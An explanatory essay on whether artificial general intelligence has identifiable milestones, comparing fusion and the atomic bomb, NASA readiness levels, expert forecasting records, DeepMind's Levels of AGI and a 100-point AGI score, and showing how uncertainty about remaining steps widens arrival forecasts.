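# Does artificial general intelligence have identifiable milestones, and what does the answer do to forecasts of its arrival?

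## What a milestone is and what it adds to a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers dispute the exact definition, but companies, academics and professional forecasters regularly publish forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Some forecasts give a single year and others give probabilities across many years. People in the field call both "timelines".

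One common objection to these dates is that nobody can say what AGI has to do or what it would need, so the dates deserve little trust. For other large technical goals, engineers can answer such questions. They can say what a fusion power plant has to do and what a settlement on Mars would need before anyone could live there. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that physicists fully understand the laws that govern fusion and that scientists agree an existing reactor blueprint will work, while AGI has no agreed underlying theory and most experts expect existing designs to fail however far anyone scales them up. The post concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably further off.

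The complaint does apply to real forecasts. *sutskever refuses to answer the q how will agi be built* criticizes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who predicted in an interview that AI models would learn like humans and then surpass them in "five to twenty" years. He also said in the interview that the field was back in an "age of research".

Fusion serves in one argument as the example of a well-specified goal, but it is also the standard example of a date that keeps slipping. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) opens with the old joke that fusion is always 20 years away, and extends the joke to AGI. Fusion could easily be an example of both, because a goal can be well specified without anyone knowing when it will be reached.

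### The finish and the steps before it

An *end criterion* is the observable condition that counts as reaching the goal. An *intermediate milestone* is an observable achievement that people believe is a step toward the goal. For fusion power, the end criterion is some version of a plant that delivers more energy than it consumes, and for the atomic bomb it was a detonation.

The atomic bomb shows that a project can have a clear end criterion before anyone knows the steps towards it. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) points out that the US government could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The end criterion, an explosion, was as clear in 1932 as in 1942, but in 1932 physicists could not yet break the problem into pieces, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on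 at the same time. By 1942 the scientific roadmap was clear enough for a huge engineering project to follow, and a planner could use its list of steps to start arguing about dates.

Researchers have had trouble defining both the starting point and the end point of progress toward AGI. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) thought that there were fairly obvious candidates for a final test, such as the Turing Test, and that the recurrent difficulty was testing for partial progress. A year later, Goertzel and other AGI researchers published a roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They were less sure about the end point, and conceded that the roadmap began with "neither a well defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result" (quoted in Adjodah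 and Hadley, 2015, *Measuring the Progress of AI Benchmark Problems*).

Researchers still don't agree on what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. The choice of concept can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the similar-sounding question of when all labour would be fully automated, it was 2116, 69 years later.

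*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) specifies a capability level before discussing timelines. The system must be at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A looser definition, such as matching people across most cognitive work, is adequate for general discussion, but any particular forecast date needs its own criterion stated next to it.

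### Three properties of a useful milestone

A milestone helps people forecast when a goal will be reached if the goal requires that milestone, they can observe that someone has reached the milestone, and they can estimate how much work remains after it.

Observation is the easiest of these to get. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers were asked what evidence would considerably change their views about machines taking over AI research. Twenty-two of the transcripts contain an answer, and coding ability came up most often, eight times. One participant wanted to see a system write 10,000 lines of correct code, which the participant thought would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Another proposed a tenfold boost to AI researchers' productivity.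 These are fairly concrete things to watch for, but evidence can change a researcher's mind without being a necessary step or showing how many steps remain.

Chess is the classic case of a milestone that people could observe perfectly well and that the goal did not obviously require. When the computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, nobody could doubt the result. Yet the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traces the popularity of the term "AGI" partly to frustration with projects of exactly this kind, which some researchers thought had lost sight of broadly capable machines. (Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objects in the same article that many of the narrow projects later helped the field along. A step can be useful without being required.)

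If a milestone is truly required for a goal, the goal cannot arrive first, so the chance of reaching the goal by a given year cannot exceed the chance of reaching the milestone by then. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) relies heavily on this. It makes AGI by 2043 depend on a list of milestones, including physical ones such as chip production and electricity supply, and the chance of meeting every requirement shrinks quickly as a list grows. If each of ten milestones has a 60% chance, given success in the ones before, the chance of reaching all ten is about 0.6%.

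Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low a figure if some of those steps can be avoided, as some may be. Early AGI systems might, for example, solve the problems of chip-making and energy themselves. The paper replies that even expensive early systems depend on many of the same milestones, so they would arrive late and leave little time before 2043 to build factories and power stations. That is a reasonable reply about physical construction, but a weaker one about any milestone that a different technical approach could skip.

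A step can also be required for AGI without being observable. Levin and Maas consider the possibility that human-level cognition rests on "computational primitives" that nobody has yet discovered. If so, AGI may well require them, but nobody can track progress towards them until they have been formulated.

That leaves the estimate of remaining work, which forecasters want most and seldom have. *Unsolved research problems on the road to agi* quotes a good example from Sutskever, who said in 2023 that his Tesla looks as if it does everything a driver does but still has a long way to go in reliability. A driverless car has to be reliable, and engineers can count its failures, but nobody could work out from either fact how many years of work remained once the car looked finished.

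Forecasters attach dates to milestones of this mixed kind. AI Futures, a forecasting project, uses the "automated coder", which it defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI coders. In the spring of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. No company is likely to face that choice in earnest, so outsiders would have to infer that the milestone had been reached. The time from there to AGI also depends on how much automated coding speeds up the rest of AI research, which is a separate and contested estimate.

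### The engineer's version

Engineering has a standard form of milestone list, NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs). The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in an actual mission. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives each level an exit criterion in the form of documented evidence. To leave level 4, for example, a team must show laboratory test results that agree with its analytical predictions.

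The scale puts observable stages of progress in order but doesn't specify how long each one takes. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* describes how chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which the NASA manager Fay Collier called "almost meteoric". Another technology could stay at level 5 for decades. A low level is still a reason to doubt a schedule, since GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds that immature technologies have led to delays and cost increases in federal programmes. But to estimate an arrival year from a level, an engineer also needs to know how long comparable technologies took to pass through the remaining levels.

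AGI fits the scale awkwardly. Level 1 assumes that someone has observed the technology's basic principles, but people disagree about whether anyone has done so for general intelligence. Level 4 requires a documented definition of the environment in which the system will work, an odd requirement for a system meant to handle unfamiliar environments.

### How much a missing list costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a forecaster loses without a list of steps. Suppose a project has three known stages left, and each takes 5 years on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 years. The expected total is 15 years. If the stages' durations are independent, slow stages and quick ones partly offset each other, and the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 years, which is precise enough to plan with.

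Now suppose the stages are the same as before, but nobody knows how many are left. There might be 1, 3 or 9, each equally likely.

| Stages left | Expected years | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 45 | 6 |
| 1, 3 or 9, equally likely | about 22 | about 17.5 |

The expected wait has grown by less than half, while the uncertainty is five times as large. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of such a total. With N for the number of stages, T for the total time, μ for the average length of a stage and σ for its standard deviation:

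Var(T) = E[N] × σ² + μ² × Var(N)

The left-hand term is the variance from not knowing how long each stage takes. The average number of stages is 4.33, so this term is 4.33 × 4, or about 17. The other term is the variance from not knowing how many stages there are. The variance of 1, 3 and 9 is about 11.6, so this term is 25 × 11.6, or about 289. Uncertainty about the number of stages therefore accounts for 289 of the total 306, or roughly 94% of the variance. A bad guess about the length of a listed stage shifts the forecast by a couple of years, and some of these errors cancel. Each unlisted stage adds five years, and there may be six or eight of them.

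Knowing more precisely how long each stage will take hardly narrows the forecast. If the forecaster knew that every stage would take exactly 5 years, the standard deviation would fall only from 17.5 to 17 years. Knowing that there were three stages would reduce it to 3.5 years.

The possible outcomes also cluster around 5, 15 and 45 years, with few near the average of 22. A forecaster who published only the average would be giving a date that is unlikely under all three possibilities.

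The expected wait can grow even when the project goes well. Suppose the team finishes a stage on schedule, after 5 years, and has not reached the goal. It has made progress, but it has also learned that more than one stage was needed. Two or eight stages now remain, with equal probability, so the expected wait from that day is 25 years, up from 22 at the start.

This result depends on how uncertain the number of stages is. If 2, 3 and 4 stages were equally likely, the expected total would still be 15 years, and the standard deviation would be only about 5.4 years, not much larger than with a firm list. The example also assumes that AGI has stages and that they come one after another, which not everyone accepts.

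### Four views

Some writers hold that nobody can date AGI because there is no *known path* to it, meaning no list of remaining steps that experts agree would be enough. The synopsis of *against agi timelines* goes further, saying the history of technology shows "you can't time things like this". Others hold that researchers can give AGI measurable milestones, as Google DeepMind sets out to do in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). A third view is that AGI is not a threshold, so there is no moment to date. Sam Altman of OpenAI leaned toward this view in 2024, when he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". A fourth view is that forecasters can do without milestones, because AGI would result from what *Thoughts on short timelines* calls "a broad trend", whose speed they can measure.

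## The view that AGI has no known path and so cannot be dated

In *against agi timelines*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that nobody can time the arrival of AGI, and he gives the example of spaceflight. Some early predictions about spaceflight came true, but the engineers who speculated about it also produced many designs that nobody has built. The good predictions are easy to pick out now that everyone knows which rockets flew, but a forecaster of AGI is like someone reading all the designs before the first launch. Landau-Taylor asks, for example, whether existing training methods would produce a self-improving system if a company ran them with much more computing power. He also objects to forecasters who conclude that AGI must be close because they can't think of any obstacles.

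Critics of the essay replied that the unbuilt spacecraft would have cost a superpower's entire GDP and earned nothing back, as people knew at the time, whereas companies have strong commercial reasons to build AGI. The cost and lack of return may explain why spaceflight stalled after a good start. But commercial incentives only help to date AGI if money and effort are enough to produce it.

### Grind and insight

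Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish between *grind*, which is progress that comes from a lot of hard work and money, and *insight*, which is progress that needs a new and unexpected idea.

People are fairly good at predicting grind. Announced release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom wildly wrong, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that the best example may be Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve.

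Insight is much harder to predict. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, dates from 1859. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove, but they seldom try to predict when someone will prove it. If AGI requires new ideas, forecasting it is harder still, because nobody can state what the missing ideas are. The problem would be milder if any one of several insights could lead to AGI on its own, but Armstrong and Sotala point out that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming this.

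None of this shows that AGI needs new ideas, but people who calculate its arrival date from the work and resources going into it have to show that it doesn't. One common argument is that AI will match people once computers perform as many operations per second as the brain. This is true only if AI needs no further insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to argue for that assumption. They thought that forecasts based on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, were among the few that justified it convincingly.

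*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the first AGI as a combination of significant insights about intelligence, such as search and gradient descent (the method by which neural networks learn from their errors). Many of these insights depend on earlier ones, so researchers have to find them in sequence, and ten times as many researchers would not make progress ten times as fast. The author believes, though not very strongly, that some of the necessary insights are still missing.

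Evolution produced human intelligence without any insight, but that doesn't settle whether engineers can do the same. In the discussion of *Views on when AGI comes*, one reader argued from evolution's success that the remaining obstacles can't be very numerous or very hard, and that engineers may get past them without a deep theory of intelligence. The author agreed that people will eventually find a method that takes far less computation than evolution did. But evolution searched a huge range of designs. Imitating the whole search would take an enormous amount of computing power, and a smaller search might leave out the part that mattered.

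### Why experts may do no better

Perhaps AI researchers can sense how close AGI is even if they can't list the steps. Psychologists have studied the kinds of task at which experts perform well, and Armstrong and Sotala summarize the results in a table:

| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
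| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis available | Only subjective analysis |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem doesn't break into parts |
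| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Forecasting AGI belongs almost entirely on the right. The only clearly favourable property that Armstrong and Sotala could find was that people expect errors. They give particular weight to feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a researcher who puts AGI thirty years away may retire before finding out anything. Someone can therefore know a great deal about how AI systems work and still have no skill at dating AGI. (In the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's.)

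A participant in the discussion *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that their median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, depended on who they had talked with most recently. It was decades away after conversations with some colleagues and less than ten years away after conversations with others, including Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures.

But the table gives more reason to distrust experts' feelings about AGI than to give up on forecasting. Experts can move their task toward the left-hand column by breaking the problem down as far as possible, building a model and checking it against available data, or making short-term predictions and seeing how those turn out. Armstrong and Sotala encourage all of this, and were surprised at how many forecasters didn't bother.

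### Progress over an unknown distance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research for decades, thought that treating progress in AI as the missing feedback rested on what he called the *first-step fallacy*. This is the assumption that any improvement in AI programs, however small, is a step along a continuum that ends in human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is nearer to the moon, but better climbing won't get it there. Melanie Mitchell restated the point in 2021, listing the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum as the first of four fallacies in AI research. Like Dreyfus, she thought the obstacle this belief overlooks is common sense.

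Dreyfus and Mitchell identify a bad inference, but this doesn't show that current AI is a dead end. Some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' gliders, for example, led to a powered aeroplane within a few years. A forecaster who avoids the first-step fallacy still has to find out whether current AI research is a step towards AGI.

Progress can make AGI look further away, even when researchers are on the right path. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that people can't appreciate the size of a task until they have solved parts of it. As AI systems learned to recognize images, write essays and pass the bar exam, people discovered how much else "human-level AI" would have to include.

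### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that AGI will probably arrive without any earlier sign that everyone accepts. He compared such a sign to a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

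Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it too. He expects no such signal for AGI. Whenever an AI system does something impressive, people can argue that the task was easier than it looked, as they did after Deep Blue won at chess, and sometimes they will be right.

This argument is mainly about when people will feel free to act. The smoke gave the students in the experiment excellent evidence of a fire. A forecaster can likewise use evidence about AGI before everyone agrees on it, so the lack of an alarm doesn't stop anyone from estimating a date.

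Yudkowsky also argues that the evidence is hard to interpret. The arrival of a technology depends on what the people on the leading project know, and most other people, including most researchers in the field, know less. Tools also improve quickly. He estimated in 2017 that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. A researcher who finds today's work painfully difficult has therefore learned little about how difficult it will be in ten years.

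At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot putting away the dishes without breaking them. The other suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes some common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems scored between 50% and 60% at the time, and within months researchers had reached about 70%. That didn't disprove the forecast, but Yudkowsky was mainly interested in how hesitant the panel became when he asked for something he could check. People who can say what AI won't do in ten years should find it easier to say what it won't do in two.

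Yudkowsky argues that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. He and Landau-Taylor both start from the premise that no one knows the path to AGI. Landau-Taylor complains about friends who are too invested in predicting AGI, whereas Yudkowsky wants people to start work on AI safety immediately because AGI might be close.

### The Wright brothers and Fermi

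Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is two anecdotes about people who failed to foresee their own success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran the first one in 1942.

Both stories have a real basis, but the details make them less impressive. The first comes from a speech Wilbur gave in France in 1908, in which he recalled a remark he had made seven years earlier, after a disappointing season of glider trials. The remark sounds more like discouragement than a considered estimate. The second comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who said that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, answered ten per cent.

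Fermi's 10% estimate may have been reasonable even though the chain reaction happened. If he gave ten different possibilities a 10% chance each, about one of them should have come true. *Failures in technology forecasting?* makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Toby Ord, who drew a similar lesson from the same period. Judging Fermi as a forecaster would require a larger, unbiased sample of his predictions. But anyone who heard him say "remote" and didn't ask for a number would have assumed a much lower chance than he did, and the same can happen when AI researchers tell the public that AGI is a long way off.

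*Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird 2020) raises other difficulties with the famous cases. Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret, so the public's surprise at Hiroshima isn't much of a test of forecasting. Some predictions also helped cause their own failure. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Szilard started thinking about chain reactions partly because the dismissal irritated him. One reader of the paper objected that this helps Yudkowsky's case, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect. The effect was unpredictable, as the reader says, but it isn't evidence about how often experts misjudge a technology when nobody reacts to what they say.

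A forecaster needs to know how often experts say "decades away" when a technology is about to arrive, and how often they say it when the technology really is decades away. Suppose the rates are 30% and 90%. Hearing experts say it should then triple the odds that the technology is distant, because 90 divided by 30 is 3, whereas if both rates were 90%, it shouldn't change the odds at all. Even if perfectly documented, the stories about Wright and Fermi show only that the first rate is above zero. To estimate both rates, someone would have to collect old forecasts without first looking at how they turned out.

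Different examples also suggest different lessons. *Some examples of technology timelines* includes flying cars, which were possible in principle but never became practical, and weather forecasts, which improved in public for years until they were extremely good. Someone could cite the first to make AGI look distant or the second to make it look gradual.

### An unknown path may be short

The 2021 LessWrong post that compares AGI with fusion argues that AGI is far away because it has no known path. Fusion, according to the post, has well-understood physics, an agreed blueprint and more money. An international consortium was building a fusion reactor with tens of billions of dollars, while the post estimates that the largest AI projects cost tens of millions, and people often called even that too expensive.

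The comparison of budgets no longer holds now that the largest AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. It was already doubtful in 2021, because it set the cost of an entire reactor against the cost of training a single AI model. A commenter pointed out at the time that the fair equivalent was all the spending on AI chips over the years it takes to build a reactor. If AGI needs only grind, a major reason the post gave for expecting fusion first is gone, but the new money may matter much less if AGI needs an insight that nobody has had.

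The three advantages might not predict which technology comes first anyway. Another commenter brought up Hitler's planned three-metre-gauge railway between European cities. It required no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it, while people landed on the moon and invented the smartphone.

But the post's main mistake is to treat an unknown path as a long one. Someone who can't list the missing steps can't rule out that only one is missing. *Views on when AGI comes* does expect missing insights, but it also calls it plausible that the field is very close and that one more insight about how to tie things together would be enough. And as a reader of *against agi timelines* points out, Landau-Taylor's essay accepts that the arguments for long timelines are as sketchy as those for short ones. Anyone who says AGI can't be dated should therefore doubt a forecast of "not this century" as much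 as a forecast of "by 2030".

### Philosophies of history

If technical knowledge can't settle the matter, people's confidence must come from somewhere else. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) attributes it largely to beliefs about how history works. The paper divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a prediction about technology, and what course technological development takes in the long run.

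Some transformationalists have openly denied that they need a known path. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, argued in 1983 that accelerating technology would inevitably lead to a singularity, a point at which it changes human life beyond recognition. He thought nobody could yet predict how this would happen, but he did not think this mattered. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a more detailed theory, in which each technology eventually levels off but new ones take over and keep overall growth exponential. On this basis he expects the singularity in the mid-2040s.

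The historian Henry Adams tried something similar more than a century ago. He started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, generalized it into a law of acceleration for technology, and later extended the law to human thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

Fisher and Severini make a good case that a computer scientist has no special authority on questions like these, which agrees with what the psychologists found about expert tasks. They probably go too far in describing the dispute as mainly philosophical, because whether AI development is speeding up or levelling off is partly a factual question that researchers can collect data on. They are also asking whether AI will transform society, and someone could be sure that it will without having any idea when.

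### A wide forecast is still a forecast

Declining to date AGI doesn't make a distant arrival the default assumption that everyone else has to argue against. One reader of *against agi timelines* replied that there is no such default, so a person who gives AGI a better than 80% chance of arriving within ten years isn't necessarily overconfident. The reader is right about the default, but it doesn't follow that every forecast is equally reasonable. Someone who admits to not knowing the path has little basis for putting 80% of the probability into a single decade, whether that decade is the next one or the 2090s.

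A forecaster who doesn't know the path can give a wide range of dates. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI needs one more insight and that each year has a 5% chance of producing it, regardless of what happened before. The chance of getting it within n years is then:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives about a 10% chance of AGI within two years, 40% within ten, 51% within fourteen and 90% within forty-five. The range is too wide for planning something like a construction project, but the forecast is inconsistent with being sure either that AGI will arrive in the next ten years or that it won't.

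If ten years then pass without the insight, the forecaster will still give even odds that it arrives within about fourteen years. The predicted date has moved back by a decade, although the forecaster made no mistake. A receding date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster was wrong, at least when the goal depends on insight.

In practice nobody knows the yearly chance either. If it is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%, the chance of an insight in the first year is their average, about 8.7%. After ten years without one, the 20% figure is much less plausible, and the chance for the following year drops to about 3.8%. Armstrong and Sotala apply the same reasoning informally to the Riemann hypothesis, which has gone unproved for so long that a proof probably isn't imminent.

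It is harder to apply to AGI, because the yearly chance has surely not stayed constant. Far more people and money go into AI now than in the 1960s, so decades of failure by a small field are weaker evidence about the current chance than they seem. The kind of work researchers do can also change. *Views on when AGI comes* gives a higher probability to AGI arriving in 2037 than in 2027, partly because researchers are now busy scaling up existing methods, and some of them will return to basic questions about intelligence if scaling stops working.

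## The view that AGI can be given measurable milestones

If AGI consists of many abilities, and researchers can test for each of them, forecasters can use those abilities as milestones and track how many are still missing. A forecaster who instead thinks AGI needs one more insight, which has the same chance of being found each year, learns very little as time passes.

Researchers have proposed several lists of milestones for AGI. Most compare AI systems with people on cognitive tasks, while some measure how much of a particular job, usually AI research, AI systems are doing. Each milestone needs an *operational definition*, which specifies the test or observation used to decide whether a system has reached it. Some proposals define their milestones this way in considerable detail, while others give very little.

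### Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It classifies systems by how well they do a task compared with people (performance) and by how wide a range of tasks they do that well (generality).

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
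| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other tasks at the Emerging level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports the same rating for systems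 of about 2024.

Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" (level 2) best matches most earlier definitions of AGI. But OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is closer to Virtuoso (level 4), and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper also uses Virtuoso's threshold, the 99th percentile. Two forecasters who expect the same progress in AI could therefore give different dates for AGI, because one means level 2 and the other means level 4.

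The levels have one advantage over chess as milestones, which is that any system that meets the standard for Expert also meets the standard for Competent. A company could still release an Emerging system one year and an Expert system the next, with no Competent system in between. Morris and colleagues themselves expect that progress between levels may be uneven.

It is also hard to tell when a system has reached a level. Morris and colleagues don't provide a test, and they leave open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system would have to pass. They expect a very high share but not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. That would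 make it harder for companies to train for the test, but a system that reached a level on this year's tasks might fall below it on next year's.

### Narrow, general and in between

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scheme has five levels of performance above "no AI" but treats generality as all or nothing. A system that went from being competent at 10% of cognitive tasks to being competent at 40% would be far more general, but it would still be classed as Emerging AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

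Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo had a similar idea in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021). They adapted NASA's nine readiness levels to AI, but rated each technology separately at several degrees of generality. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner is a finished product, while a robot that can do any housework is still a research project. They found that narrow technologies can reach high readiness levels, but more general ones could not yet do so.

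This makes NASA's scale less awkward to apply to AI, because engineers can describe a vacuum cleaner's working environment even if they can't describe an AGI's. But a finished narrow product may contribute nothing to the general one. The vacuum cleaner reached level 9 without the hands that a household robot needs. Engineers have also made readiness scales for algorithms, manufacturing and machine learning, among other things. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) notes that autonomous systems are especially hard to assess because their capabilities develop so quickly.

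### A score out of 100

The most fully specified proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), gives AI systems numerical scores. It defines AGI as a system with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. The theory groups tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together, and treats each group as a broad ability. The paper uses ten abilities, worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

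| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
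| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and creating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and calculating quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning show how test results turn into a score. Deduction is worth 2 points, and a system can earn both by matching the human accuracy of 86% on a set of logic puzzles, provided it hasn't memorized them. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, is also worth 2 points and requires human-level results on two sets of questions. Planning is worth 1 point and requires 90% on two benchmarks. GPT-5 got full points for all three.

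Induction is worth 4 points. The test is Raven's matrices, in which people work out which piece is missing from a grid of patterns. The system takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, and each time it earns 1 point for reaching the 50th percentile of people or 2 for reaching the 90th. GPT-5 earned 2 points. The remaining point is for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game where the rule changes without warning and the player has to infer the new one from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 didn't earn this point, so its total was 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 7.

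These thresholds make the score an uneven measure of progress. A system that improves from the 51st to the 89th percentile on the matrices gains no points, but gains one on reaching the 90th.

Anyone can check a score by giving a system the tasks, although some descriptions leave room for judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders' totals to differ somewhat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, adds that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. For example, a person who can plan a trip when asked may still be very bad at noticing that a trip needs planning.

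### How much is left after 57%

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 more months, and a system would reach 100% in early 2029. But long-term memory storage scored zero both times, so a line through those two results never reaches the 10 points needed for full marks.

Two results are too few for a serious forecast of either kind. But the calculation shows that the total is a poor guide to the remaining work, which may depend almost entirely on the ability that has improved least. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage as having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten results instead of only the total. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year because the missing points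 correspond to hard research problems, including continual learning and getting systems to stop making things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against mistaking a workaround for the ability it replaces. AI companies partly make up for the lack of long-term memory with very large *context windows*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so that a user can supply a whole codebase along with a question. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is too expensive and unreliable for work that builds on weeks of experience. They may be right, but if the workaround is good enough, a system could do the work of a well-educated adult for most practical purposes while still scoring zero on memory storage, and this milestone would not be required.

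### Another list of ten

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also lists ten abilities, but a different set. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, but DeepMind leaves it off its list and recommends measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind lists social cognition separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities.

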